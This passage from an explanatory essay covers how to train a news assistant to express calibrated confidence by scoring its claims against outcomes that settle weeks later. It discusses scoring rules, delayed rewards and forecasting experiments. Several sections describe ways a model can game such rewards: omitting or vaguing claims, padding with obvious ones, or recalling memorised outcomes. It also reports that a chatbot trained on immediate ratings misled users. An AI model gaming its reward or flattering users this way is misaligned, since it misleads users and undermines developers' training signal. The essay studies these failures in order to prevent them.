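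Over many claims, the calibrated model usually has the better total score, even though it scores worse on most of them. If the claims are independent, the overconfident model has the better total 70% of the time after one claim, about 15% of the time after ten, and about 2% after fifty. Reinforcement learning adds up small adjustments from thousands of claims, so the total matters more than the number of claims on which a model scores better.

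Smaller errors in confidence take far more data to detect. The calibrated model's average advantage reaches twice its standard error after about 54 claims when the other model reports 0.95, but only after more than 1,300 when the other model reports 0.75. A developer can probably correct gross overconfidence about early tolls with a modest archive, but needs a much larger one to teach a model that one kind of report holds up 70% of the time and another 75%.

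The claims also have to be independent, and news claims often aren't. If five sites quote the same rescuer, their tolls are either all right or all wrong. Suppose a training set contains 20 claims from each of 10 disasters, and the errors within a disaster have a correlation of 0.5. By the usual formula for clustered samples, those 200 claims carry about as much information as 19 independent ones. Scoring one event at several times raises the same problem. Ye and colleagues turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks by asking about most events on more than one date, each time with only the evidence available by then. A developer could similarly score answers about the derailment from 4 p.m., 8 p.m. and the next morning against the coroner's count. The model would practice with different evidence, but the derailment would still have only one outcome. On one of their two benchmarks, Ye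 and colleagues accounted for this by resampling whole events when they computed confidence intervals.

More data doesn't correct biased labels. On the five-hour labels from the earlier example, a model that cannot tell the claims apart scores best by reporting 0.85 instead of the correct 0.60. A larger archive would only bring its answer closer to 0.85.

But the objection is no longer persuasive when there are enough independent events and the labels are fair. The unavoidable part of the penalty, *q*(1 − *q*), is the same for every model given the same evidence. A model that reports justified doubt is penalized on each claim, but any other report would increase its average penalty.

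### Why calibration is not enough

A model can be perfectly calibrated without having learned anything about the news. Of the 200 claims used earlier, 95 of the 100 arrest reports and 60 of the 100 early death tolls prove true. A model that gives every claim a probability of 77.5% is perfectly calibrated, because 155 of the 200 are true.

The Brier score exposes this. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the average score into three parts. Sort *N* claims into groups by the probability that the model reported. In group *k* there are *n*ₖ claims, the model reported *p*ₖ, and a share *o*ₖ proved true. The share over all claims is *o*. Then

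average Brier score = (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*p*ₖ − *o*ₖ)² − (1/*N*) Σ *n*ₖ(*o*ₖ − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero if each group's claims prove true as often as the model reported. The sum after the minus sign is the resolution, which lowers the penalty. It is large when the model has sorted the claims into groups that differ widely in how often their claims prove true. The last term depends only on the claims and is 0.174 for these 200.

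| Model | Report for arrests | Report for tolls | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States everything flatly | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.051 | 0 | 0.225 |
| Gives the overall rate every time | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0 | 0 | 0.174 |
| Separates the two but is too sure | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.176 |
| Separates the two and is calibrated | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.031 | 0.144 |

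The model that gives the overall rate for every claim is the numerical version of the over-hedged answer, since it expresses the same doubt about the arrest as about the toll. Resolution is close to what provisionality requires, because it rises only when a model expresses more doubt about the claims that are less reliable. The third row shows how comparing totals can mislead. That model correctly treats tolls as less certain than arrests, but its overconfidence gives it a slightly worse score than a model that treats them alike. A developer who saw only the totals might discard the more promising model, even though overconfidence is fairly easy to correct afterwards and missing knowledge is not.

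Resolution also depends on what the model finds. Ye and colleagues divide a forecaster's shortfall into an information gap, due to available evidence the model didn't find, and a reporting gap, due to misjudging the evidence it did find. Suppose a hospital near the derailment announced at 3:30 p.m. that it had received six bodies and expected no more. An assistant that gave the toll of 14 a 60% probability would have an information gap if it never found the announcement, and a reporting gap if it had read it. Scoring against the later verdict penalizes both, so if the model runs its own searches during training, the same reward can improve its searches as well as its judgment. Ye and colleagues found both kinds of gains, but on questions about future events.

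### Getting a probability out of prose

An assistant that writes "police are reportedly holding one person" hasn't given the grader a *p*. There are three main ways to get one.

A developer can train a model to give a numerical confidence score with its answer. In *LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a model wrote a score from 0 to 10 after each sentence of a long answer. A second model checked each sentence against reference material, and a reward based on the log score was highest when the confidence matched the second model's verdict. For news, the developer could hide the scores from the user and replace the second model's check with labels assigned once the outcome is known.

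Scoring a hidden confidence number for each sentence gives the cleanest score, but it does not score the wording. Zhang and colleagues deliberately did not penalize statements for being false and expected the model only to give false ones low confidence. A model can therefore earn full reward for a sentence that states a claim without hedging, as long as the hidden number is right. One number per sentence is also too coarse for news. The one-sentence derailment answer suggested earlier makes three claims, each with a different probability.

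A developer can write a table that translates phrases into probabilities, with "probably" counting as 70%, for instance, and score each phrase as if the model had reported the number. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) ties hedges to ranges of confidence in this way, using a meta-analysis of how people interpret 35 common expressions.

The table is easy to use and anyone can inspect it, but people don't agree on the entries. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people use or understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, and they take the same phrase to mean a higher probability when the event is a common one. "Likely" should therefore suggest a higher probability for an arrest than for a bomb. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to assign probabilities to eleven expressions.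 The models ranked the expressions much as people do but generally gave them higher probabilities. They put "possible" at about 51% on average, compared with 37% for people.

Models don't use hedges consistently either. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, estimated how confident 13 models were when they used a given phrase by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the answers conflicted. They then used a phrase's average confidence on one set of questions to predict the model's confidence on others. The typical error was between 0.08 and 0.16 on similar questions, and between 0.12 and 0.29 on a different kind of task. This counts against using a table to infer an existing model's confidence from its hedges, but less so against using one as a reward, since training against fixed entries might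 itself make a model's usage more regular.

News writing mostly expresses doubt through attributions such as "reportedly", "police say" and "according to rescuers". How much doubt they convey depends on who is speaking and about what, a difficulty that none of these experiments addresses. None of the eleven expressions that Petridis and colleagues tested is an attribution. The table's entries have to come from readers. If a developer filled them in from the model's own record, so that "reportedly" meant 60% because 60% of the model's "reportedly" claims proved true, the model would be calibrated by definition, whatever readers took the word to mean.

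**A second model can read the whole answer** and estimate how likely a reader would now think each claim is. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*. They turned trivia questions with known answers into broader requests, such as to write a paragraph about the subject. The model being trained wrote the paragraph without seeing the original question. A simulated reader, built from two other models, then listed the possible answers in the paragraph and gave each a probability. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

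The model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, learned to write sentences such as "I estimate with 75% confidence that...". Human and simulated readers of its paragraphs made much better calibrated guesses than readers of paragraphs from a model trained only to be factual, with comparable or better accuracy. Of the three methods, this one is closest to what matters in news, which is what the user believes after reading. But the topics were trivia and science with settled answers. Band and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the model's confidence statements were percentages, which are easy to read, so their result doesn't establish that a second model would interpret "reportedly" as a person does.

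A more serious weakness is that knowing the outcome can change how a reader interprets the confidence an answer expresses. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024) asked ten models to judge how confident a speaker was, regardless of whether the speaker was right. Seven interpreted phrases expressing uncertainty roughly as people do. But their readings shifted with the truth of the statement much more than people's did. According to Petridis and colleagues' summary, the models took the same phrase to express more confidence when they believed the statement.

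In retroactive scoring, this bias would weaken the reward where it should be strongest. Suppose the assistant wrote flatly that at least 14 people died, which would leave an ordinary reader 95% sure. A reader model that has since learned the official count was lower might estimate that confidence at 80%, and the penalty would fall from 0.90 to 0.64. The penalty for needless doubt would shrink too. If "police may be holding someone" leaves people at 50% but a model that knows about the arrest estimates 70%, the penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.09.

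Telling the reader model to ignore its prior knowledge may not be enough, since the models in the 2024 experiment failed at roughly that task. A reader model whose training ended before the event, and which cannot search, is safer. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how confident various hedges sound by putting them into statements that nobody could verify. A news developer could take a similar precaution by changing the names and places in an answer before the reader model receives it. The model in training might also learn wording that sways the reader model but not people. Band and colleagues limited this risk by penalizing the model for drifting too far from its starting point, and periodic checks with human readers would limit it further.

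Yeh and colleagues also argue that a hedge corresponds to a spread of beliefs across readers rather than one number. Suppose a claim has a 40% chance of being true and the assistant writes that it "might" be, which half of its readers take as 20% and half as 60%. The average belief is 40%, so a grader who scores the average finds nothing wrong. If she scores each reader and then averages, the expected squared error is 0.28, compared with 0.24 for an answer that everyone reads as 40%. The difference, 0.04, is the variance of the readers' beliefs. Scoring readers one at a time therefore rewards clear wording without requiring more labels.

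Yeh and colleagues used their method to revise answers a model had already written. Their software estimates how confident an answer sounds, adjusts that estimate against past accuracy, looks up hedges that match the adjusted figure, and has a model rewrite the text. This improved calibration by up to 58% on question-answering tests. The method could fix the wording of an assistant that already has good probabilities, but it can't improve their resolution, meaning how well they separate true claims from false ones.

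For news, the hidden number and the second reader seem to work best together. If the model records 60% for the toll and the second reader infers 95% from its answer, the wording overstates the model's confidence. If both are at 95% and the toll proves wrong, the model has misjudged the evidence. A phrase table is probably most useful as a quick check that the second reader still interprets words as people do.

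### What silence should cost

All of this assumes that the assistant mentions the claim. If the grader scores only the claims in an answer, and every score is a penalty, the best answer is an empty one. An assistant that reports its confidence honestly receives an average penalty of 0.0475 for an arrest with a 95% chance of being true, and 0.24 for an early toll with a 60% chance. It can avoid both penalties by leaving the claims out. Averaging the penalty over the claims in an answer doesn't help much, because the assistant can still keep its average low by stating only a near-certain claim, such as that a train derailed.

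Vagueness is a milder form of the same trick, since "several people died" is much less likely to be wrong than an exact number. Band and colleagues saw something similar in one of their models, which scored surprisingly well on accuracy when writing biographies. They attribute this to a larger share of less precise claims, which still counted as correct.

The reverse mistake is to reward each claim separately. If the reward for a claim is 0.25 minus its Brier score, any claim the model can predict better than a coin toss earns a positive reward on average, so the model gains by adding obvious claims, such as that trains run on rails. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports this kind of padding. A model whose reward put heavy weight on detail made 88% more factual claims than the original model and was more precise, but a judge preferred its answers only 45.7% of the time. A reward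 for relevance, without the heavy weight on detail, raised that to 54.4%.

The better solution is to fix the list of claims before the model answers and score every claim on it, whether or not the answer mentions it. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) is a precedent for preparing a checklist of facts for each question in advance. For news, the list can come from the claims the developer extracted from the frozen articles. An unmentioned claim gets a default probability *d*. If the model's own probability for the claim is *q*, omitting it has an expected penalty of (*d* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), and reporting *q* lowers that penalty by (*d* − *q*)². The rule remains proper because the default doesn't depend on the answer.

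The default probability assigned to claims an answer omits affects which claims the assistant learns to mention. Band and colleagues in effect used zero, since their reader gave no probability to answers missing from the text. Combined with a log score, a default of zero penalizes the omission of any true claim very heavily. That suits a trivia question with one answer, but it would push a news assistant to mention every rumor on the list. A default of 50% is also bad, though it looks neutral. Suppose the rumor that a bomb derailed the train has a 2% chance of being true. Dismissing it would improve the expected score by 0.23, compared with 0.20 for reporting the arrest and only 0.01 for giving the toll. The assistant would therefore learn to open by dismissing the bomb rumor, even if the user had never heard it.

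A more sensible default is what the user would believe without the answer. Somebody who knows only that a passenger train derailed might give 10% to the arrest, 10% to a toll of at least 14, and 2% to a bomb. Mentioning the arrest now gains 0.72, the toll 0.25 and the bomb nothing. A user who asks who planted the bomb presumably thinks there was one, so the default for that claim should be much higher, and correcting her becomes worthwhile. The second reader can estimate these defaults from the question alone, before it sees the answer. A small penalty for length would then remove claims that barely change what the user believes.

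The list must leave out anything that the assistant ought to withhold, such as the name of a suspect whom the police haven't charged. Otherwise the assistant would lose points for withholding it. The list also doesn't cover anything the model adds. For example, the bad derailment answer called the person in custody "the man responsible", which no source had said and no list would contain. A grader has to catch such additions by checking the sources, which can be done the same day.

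The table applies the whole method to the derailment, with two claims on the list and a default of 10% for each. The readers' beliefs are invented. The answers are the three from earlier, plus one that says only that a train has derailed. The last column assumes that reports of arrests turn out to be true 95% of the time and early tolls 60%.

| Answer at 4 p.m. | Belief in arrest | Belief in toll | Penalty if the toll is false | Penalty if the toll holds | Expected penalty |
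|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions neither claim | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.82 | 1.62 | 1.26 |
| Over-hedged | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.89 | 0.65 |
| Flat | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.41 |
| Good | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |

The two middle penalty columns assume that the arrest proves true, as it did. The good answer has the lowest expected penalty by a wide margin, but another answer scores better in each of these columns. The over-hedged answer scores best when the coroner counts 9 dead, and the flat answer would have scored best if the reported toll had been correct. A developer who trained on this crash alone would teach the model to be vague or overconfident, depending on the count.

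## Running the training when rewards arrive late

A grader can't apply any of these scores until the claim settles, which may take weeks for an early death toll. A developer can handle the wait in two ways. In replay training, she picks past events whose outcomes she knows and has the current model answer as if it were still the day of the event. In live training, she stores the assistant's answers to users and rewards each one when its claims settle.

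### Replay and live training compared

For the derailment, the two methods differ at every step:

| Step | Replay training | Live training |
|---|---|---|
| Gather the evidence | Archived pages saved before 4 p.m. | The pages the assistant really found at 4 p.m. |
| Answer | Today's model writes several answers | That day's model wrote one answer, for a user |
| Settle the claim | The label is already on file | The label arrives weeks later |
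| Update | Adjusts the model that has just answered | Adjusts a model that has changed since it answered |

Replay is fast once the labels exist. Turtel and colleagues had their model answer each of 5,120 training questions four times, scored the answers immediately, and updated the model after every 32 questions, for 160 updates in total. But replay relies on old data, and their training questions had cutoff times between July 2024 and January 2025, about a year before they published. A lag that long could matter for claims about faked videos, though probably not for initial casualty counts.

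*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a live system for training models to forecast. At 8 p.m. each day, the software gave a model 500 questions that were due to resolve the next day. The model had to search the web at least once before giving a probability, and the software stored its searches and four answers to each question. At 8:30 the next evening, the software looked up the outcomes, attached rewards to the stored answers and updated the model. Three small open models mostly improved over eight days of this training. The software built its questions from 72 websites and used no conversations with users.

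The one-day wait was too short for many questions. On average, 35.65% had no retrievable outcome at 8:30 p.m., and Han and colleagues discarded them after that single attempt, which they acknowledge wastes useful data. Discarding unsettled news claims would also leave too many "true" labels, because false claims tend to settle later.

A longer wait creates a different problem, because the reward then applies to an answer that the current model might never write. The usual correction multiplies the reward's effect by the probability that the current model would write that answer, divided by the probability that the old model would have written it. This ratio becomes extreme for long answers. If each of 200 words has become 2% more likely, the whole answer has become about 52 times as likely (1.02²⁰⁰).

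Training software therefore usually applies the ratio to one word or word fragment at a time and clips it, typically at 20%, so a rewarded word stops affecting the update once its probability has risen by more than that. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) reports a simulation in which ten clipped updates from the same stored answers barely affected calibration. That is reassuring for a delay of a day, but six weeks of training could change a model far more than ten updates do.

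A developer can avoid the correction by storing the user's question and the pages the assistant found. When the claim settles, the current model answers the same question from the same pages, and the training becomes replay. Nobody appears to have tested this for news, but it keeps later knowledge out of the evidence, because the assistant collected the pages when the user asked, and it trains the model on questions people really ask.

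Waiting for the label still means keeping users' questions for weeks, and some are sensitive. The woman who asked about the chlorine leak revealed roughly where she lives. The safest approach is probably to write a new question about the same claim and delete hers, since the label concerns only the leak.

### Each new model uses up old events

Replay works only with events that the model's training data doesn't cover. A model that has read the coroner's count of 9 can earn full reward from memory, without weighing the evidence. Every new base model (the general model this training starts from) therefore makes part of the archive useless. A developer could keep training an older model, for which more events qualify, but Lee and colleagues point out that it would be less capable and know less about recent events.

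Suppose a developer starts training on 5 December 2026 with a model whose training text ends on 30 June. She leaves a month's margin in case some later text slipped in, and allows six weeks for claims to settle, so she can use events from 1 August to 24 October, which is 85 days. If she follows 50 events a day and extracts 20 claims from each (both figures are invented), she gets 4,250 events and 85,000 claims. At the 3.5% error rate assumed earlier, about 3,000 of those claims are false. By comparison, Ye and colleagues trained on 1,028 events.

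Claims of a particular kind are much scarcer. If one event a day has a doubtful early death toll, she has only 85 tolls. That may be enough to detect severe overconfidence, but detecting the small error in the earlier comparison took more than 1,300 independent claims. At one toll a day, that would take over three and a half years, and by then she would have replaced the base model several times.

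A newer model has even fewer usable events. If its training text ended on 30 September, the same margin and wait would leave none until 13 December. Ye and colleagues were stricter and used only events from after the model's public release. A developer can start earlier than outside researchers because she knows when she stopped collecting text.

A short window also gives a narrow sample. Lee and colleagues warn that a model trained on economic data from a boom may do badly in a recession. Similarly, many claims from August to October are about hurricanes, but few are about blizzards.

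They suggest two ways to use older events, one of which is to choose facts that the model remembers poorly. This suits news fairly well, since a model may remember a famous disaster but not the first toll reported after a minor crash. The developer would ask the model about each claim without giving it any evidence, and keep the claims it can't answer. This test can miss things the model does remember. One version of GPT-4o denied knowing about a meeting between Biden and Xi, but described it when asked differently.

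Lee and colleagues also suggest inventing an alternative outcome and writing fictional news articles that lead up to it. In one version of the derailment, for example, the coroner would count 15 dead. To keep the invented outcomes realistic, they propose choosing them according to the model's own probabilities. Training on these articles might teach a model to read the evidence instead of relying on memory, but it can't teach how often early tolls hold up, because if the model wrongly gives them a 90% chance, they would hold up in 90% of the invented cases.

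Training data is scarce in forecasting too. The LessWrong post *OpenForecaster* calls it the main bottleneck for training AI forecasters and rejects waiting for future events as "too slow a feedback loop". News has an advantage because a single event yields many claims, although they are not independent.

### How four answers to one claim become an update

Most of these experiments use GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the method described earlier that compares several answers to the same question. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, and the update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

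The version of claim A that rests on one local site's report has a 70% chance of being true. Suppose the model's four answers give it probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 and 0.95, and the reward is the negative Brier score. If A proves true, the rewards are −0.25, −0.09, −0.01 and −0.0025, with an average of −0.088. The answer of 0.95 therefore has an advantage of about 0.086.

| Reported probability | Advantage if A is true | Advantage if A is false | Average advantage | Average after dividing by the standard deviation |
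|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.162 | +0.363 | −0.004 | −0.72 |
| 0.70 | −0.002 | +0.123 | +0.036 | +0.13 |
| 0.90 | +0.078 | −0.197 | −0.004 | +0.32 |
| 0.95 | +0.086 | −0.289 | −0.027 | +0.27 |

If A proves true, the update favors 0.95 most, and if A proves false, it favors 0.5. But when the two outcomes are weighted by their probabilities, 0.7 and 0.3, only the honest report of 0.7 has a positive average advantage. If all four answers gave the same probability, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the claim.

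The log score has the same best answer but affects training differently. Its average advantages for these four answers are +0.058, +0.140, −0.014 and −0.184, so it also reinforces 0.5 and strongly discourages 0.95. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* makes the general point that proper scores with the same ideal report can still train a model differently when data are limited.

The last column of the table shows the results after also dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, the distorting step described earlier. That standard deviation is 0.100 if A is true and 0.260 if it is false. With this step, the answer of 0.9 gains the most, and 0.95 goes from worst to second best.

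Bereket and Leskovec measured the effect in a simulation with 20 categories of question, each with its own probability of a "yes". With division by the standard deviation, the trained model gave nearly every category a probability of 1% or 99%, the lowest and highest available. Its probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points without the division. Judged only by which side of 50% the model chose, both versions were right 75% of the time. A real language model predicting the results of gene experiments showed the same pattern. PPO and RLOO, two other common training methods that don't divide by the standard deviation, also produced well-calibrated models.

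A penalty for departing from the starting model can distort the score as well. Developers use one to stop a model from drifting into strange wording that happens to earn reward. Suppose the starting model's probabilities for early tolls follow a bell curve with mean *m* and variance *s*², the true probability is *q*, and the penalty has weight *β*. With the Brier reward and the usual penalty, known as KL divergence, the trained model's average report is then approximately

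(*βm* + 2*s*²*q*)/(*β* + 2*s*²).

Suppose the starting model's reports have a mean of 0.90 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true probability is 0.60. A penalty weight of 0.001 gives an average report of 0.65. A weight of 0.01 gives 0.80, so two-thirds of the overconfidence remains. The distortion is worst when the starting model is consistently overconfident, because its reports then have a small variance *s*², and training has little variation to select from. Bereket and Leskovec used a weight of 0.001 and still got good calibration, so a small penalty is probably acceptable.

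### What can replace the label during the wait

A developer who doesn't want to wait six weeks can score answers against an estimate of the outcome. The main options are human forecasts, prediction market prices, a later estimate by the model itself, and simulated outcomes.

A market price combines the judgments of many bettors, is available immediately, and is much less noisy than an outcome. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* showed how noise hurts training, using school arithmetic problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. One model was rewarded according to how close it came to the correct answer. For another, the software treated the correct answer as a percentage, drew a random yes or no with that probability, and scored the model against the draw. After 512 examples, the first model was right about 75% of the time. The second was right about 65% of the time,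 slightly less often than a model rewarded only for using the right format.

The same thesis then trained models on prices from 512 heavily traded Polymarket questions, and their forecasts moved closer to the market. Its attempts to train on real outcomes failed, and the models answered 50% to every question. Noise may not be the only cause. According to a note added in October 2026, those runs still divided by the standard deviation, which weakens the result. This division does little harm when training on prices, because each question has only one possible label instead of two with different spreads.

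The LessWrong post *We should be scaling RL on forecasting* describes switching from prices to real outcomes once the training environment had improved. Its author found prices easier to train on but says they introduced "limits and biases". *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu et al., 2026) similarly describes the choice as a trade-off between variance and bias.

Suppose a kind of claim proves true 70% of the time, but the market prices it at 75%. A single outcome, 0 or 1, is a poor estimate of 70%, with a variance of 0.21. The average of *N* independent outcomes has a variance of 0.21/*N*, while the price's squared error stays at 0.0025 however many claims the developer adds. Beyond 84 claims, the average is more accurate than the price. Prices are therefore most useful for rare kinds of events, as Lee and colleagues argue.

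A model trained only on market prices can't learn to beat the market, so some researchers combine prices with outcomes. Lee and colleagues describe a project by Danny Halawi and others that accepted any forecast between the price and a point 15 percentage points closer to the outcome. If the price was 60% and the event happened, forecasts from 60% to 75% counted as correct. But a model that repeated the price would be counted correct every time. A weighted average of two Brier scores, one against the price and one against the outcome, avoids this. If the price has weight *w*, the forecast with the best expected score is *w* times the price plus (1 − *w*) times the true probability, and the developer can reduce *w* as outcomes become known.

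For news, the bigger problem is that many claims have no prediction market. Bettors may trade on whether a president is in custody, but hardly anyone opens a market on the death toll of a train crash two hours after it happens. Panels of human forecasters are rarely available in time either.

Training on prices also didn't teach the models to doubt what they read. In one example from the thesis, a model was given a summary with the false conclusion that a ceasefire between Israel and Iran had broken down in a way that met the market's rules. The trained model gave the event a 100% chance, while the market gave it 0.6%. Such errors consistently misled all the trained models. This result is discouraging because a news assistant has to learn to doubt what it reads, though the models were small and could not check the summaries.

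The model's own later estimate is available for any claim. Lee and colleagues propose scoring an earlier forecast against one made after more information has arrived. By noon on the day after the derailment, an assistant that has read the hospitals' statements might put the chance of at least 14 deaths at 30%. The developer can then use 0.3 as a temporary label for the answer given at 4 p.m. the day before, after waiting about 20 hours instead of six weeks.

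If the later estimates are well calibrated, they average out to the true probability and are less noisy than outcomes. Otherwise, the model learns to repeat its own mistakes. For example, the sites that quoted the mistaken rescuer may still carry the figure at noon the next day. The later estimate might then be 80%, and training on it would make the original error worse. The developer should therefore check these estimates against settled labels before using them, and replace each one when the real label arrives.

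Simulating the outcome removes the wait for rewards. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) noticed that people rate advice before they know how it turns out, which rewards a chatbot for raising false hopes. In their main experiment, a chatbot helped simulated customers choose between products. A larger language model simulated the customer's decision and what followed, such as discovering that a television lacked the required 8K resolution, and only then rated the chatbot.

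The researchers then tested the trained chatbots on 200 people. Right after the conversation, people rated the chatbot trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the one trained with hindsight 3.69. After learning whether the products met their needs, they rated the first chatbot 2.65 and the second 3.71. Among buyers, 64% regretted their purchase with the first chatbot and 23% with the second.

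This is good evidence that immediate approval can reward misleading answers. But the simulated customer could discover the truth because the researchers had a table of every product's features, and nobody has such a table for the derailment. A simulator would have to estimate whether the toll will hold, and if it estimates that early tolls hold 80% of the time, a proper score will train the chatbot to answer 80%. The chatbot can't influence the simulated outcome with persuasive wording, which prevents flattery but doesn't make the simulator's estimate more accurate.

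Simulation may be more useful for estimating how much harm mistakes do. A simulator could model what happens to the woman near the chlorine tank if the assistant reassures her and the gas escapes, or warns her and it doesn't. Those results would help set the threshold for speaking, while the model would learn how likely a leak is from settled labels. Using simulation and labels this way is an inference from the shopping experiments, and nobody has tested it on news.

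### What theory says about delay

Mathematicians use "regret" to mean how much worse a learner does in total than the best fixed rule it could have followed from the start. In *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) found that delay adds to regret when outcomes follow fixed probabilities, but multiplies it when an adversary can choose them.

If the probabilities stay fixed, a six-week delay adds roughly six weeks of mistakes at the start, however long the learner continues. After that, new feedback arrives every day, though it is about older claims.

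A simple method for the adversarial case shows why delay multiplies regret. With a 42-day delay, a developer could run 43 separate learners in rotation, one per day, so that each gets its feedback before its next turn. But each then learns from only one day in 43. If regret normally grows with the square root of the number of days, their combined regret is √43, or about 6.6, times as large as it would be without the delay.

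News contains both kinds of problem. Early death tolls roughly follow fixed probabilities, but propagandists adapt. If an assistant learns to trust stories attributed to a respected magazine, propagandists can attribute more false stories to that magazine, and the assistant may repeat them for six weeks before it receives any label marking them false. Same-day source checks are therefore most valuable for claims that somebody may have planted.

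These results are for learners much simpler than language models, so the factor of 6.6 does not predict how an assistant would perform. Later researchers have studied delays of unknown length, and *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2025) considers losses that curve, as the Brier score does.

### When a label changes after training

A settled label can still turn out to be wrong. Suppose the developer trains on a count of 9 deaths, and three months later an inquest finds that hospitals had failed to report 6 more people who died that afternoon. That brings the toll to 15, so the label on claim B changes from false to true.

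An isolated reversal barely matters. If 1% of labels are wrong at random, the best report for an early toll moves only from 0.60 to 0.598, by the formula given earlier for label errors. The developer can correct the label in her archive for the next training run.

Reversals that share a cause are more serious. If a government admits that it hid deaths for a year, every label that relied on its counts becomes doubtful, and most of the errors are in the same direction. The developer can find those labels only if she recorded which source settled each claim. She can then correct or remove them and repeat the training from a copy of the model saved before it trained on them.

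Trying to cancel the old updates by training in the opposite direction is less reliable than repeating the training, because the model has since changed and an equal and opposite reward no longer cancels the original update. Repeating the training is practical in replay, where a run may need only a few hundred updates. With live training, it is possible only if the developer kept the answers.

### Many claims from one event

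Because claims from one event are not independent, a heavily reported disaster can dominate training. If a war produces 200 claims and a train crash 20, equal weights give the war ten times the influence. For *n* claims from one event whose errors have a correlation of *r*, the developer can give each claim a weight of

1/(1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

With a correlation of 0.5, the 20 claims from the crash have a combined weight of 1.90 and the 200 from the war 1.99. The correlation will be lower for unrelated claims, such as an arrest and a road closure, so she should estimate it separately for different kinds of claims.

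Weighting doesn't prevent the model from memorizing the event's outcome. Suppose one update penalizes the model for accepting the toll of 14 at 4 p.m., and a later update includes a question about the same toll at 8 p.m. The model may correctly reject the toll because of the earlier penalty, even though the evidence at 8 p.m. still supported it, and so earn a higher reward without any improvement in judgment.

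Repeated passes over the same events carry the same risk, and Lee and colleagues warn that this repetition can push forecasts toward 0% or 100%. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training on more than 100,000 events in sequence, with a rule for stopping early if the model began to collapse. For news, the developer can put all of an event's claims and cutoff times into the same update, so the model answers every question about the derailment before it is trained on the coroner's count.

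## What training on later outcomes has achieved

Several research groups have used later outcomes to train language models to forecast, and the models usually became more accurate and much better calibrated. None of the experiments described below trained an assistant on settled news claims. Any conclusion about whether the method would work for breaking news is therefore an inference from forecasting, and it depends on what the models learned as well as how much their scores improved.

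### Gains in accuracy and calibration

In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025), Turtel, Franklin and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 yes-or-no questions from Polymarket. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave the model only headlines from before that date. The reward was the negative Brier score. They tested the model on 1,265 questions whose forecast dates all fell after the last training question had resolved.

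The best training method tested lowered the Brier score from 0.215 to 0.199 and the calibration error from 0.089 to 0.067. Calibration error here is the average gap between the stated probabilities and the share of events that happened, so it fell from about 9 percentage points to 7.

The researchers then added 100,000 automatically generated questions and combined seven forecasts for each test question, which improved the Brier score by 0.009, to 0.190. Training on the original 10,000 questions had improved it by 0.016. Because the researchers made both changes at once, the result doesn't show how much the extra data helped. OpenAI's o1, a much larger model, scored 0.202. Polymarket's own prices scored 0.151, so all these changes closed only about two-fifths of the gap between the original model and the bettors.

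In *Future-as-Label*, Turtel and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen3-32B, with the log score as the reward. On 293 questions from Metaculus, its Brier score fell from 0.247 to 0.179 and its calibration error from 0.218 to 0.104. Taking the median of seven forecasts from the untrained model gave a Brier score of only 0.239, so the gain did not come from averaging out noise. An untrained model from the same family with seven times as many parameters scored 0.211. However, the starting score was weak, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

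The table compares each model before and after training. The 2025 experiment, *Future-as-Label* and the comparison of scoring rules used different test questions, so their scores are not comparable with one another.

| Experiment | Training questions | Reward | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turtel and colleagues, 2025 | 10,000 | Brier | 0.215 → 0.199 | 0.089 → 0.067 |
| The same, with more data and seven forecasts | 110,000 | Brier | 0.215 → 0.190 | 0.089 → 0.062 |
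| *Future-as-Label*, Metaculus questions | 5,120 | Log | 0.247 → 0.179 | 0.218 → 0.104 |
| *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* | 7,076 | Brier | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.057 |
| The same | 7,076 | Log | 0.186 → 0.165 | 0.110 → 0.043 |

All three papers come wholly or partly from Lightning Rod Labs, which sells the data tools used in them and so has an interest in showing that the tools work. The *Future-as-Label* result is more credible because the company has released the training data and the trained model, and because it did not write the Metaculus questions.

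Other groups have reported gains. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)* (2026) describes how Mantic, which builds AI forecasting systems, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on about 10,000 questions. The model's score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, on a scale where answering 50% every time earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100. Mantic's software had researched each question beforehand and given the model a summary, along with tools for building a forecast. Without the summaries and tools, training added 3 points instead of 7. Mantic has a commercial interest too. Two of the experiments described below come from groups that are not forecasting companies, one led from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems and the other from Georgia Tech and Amazon.

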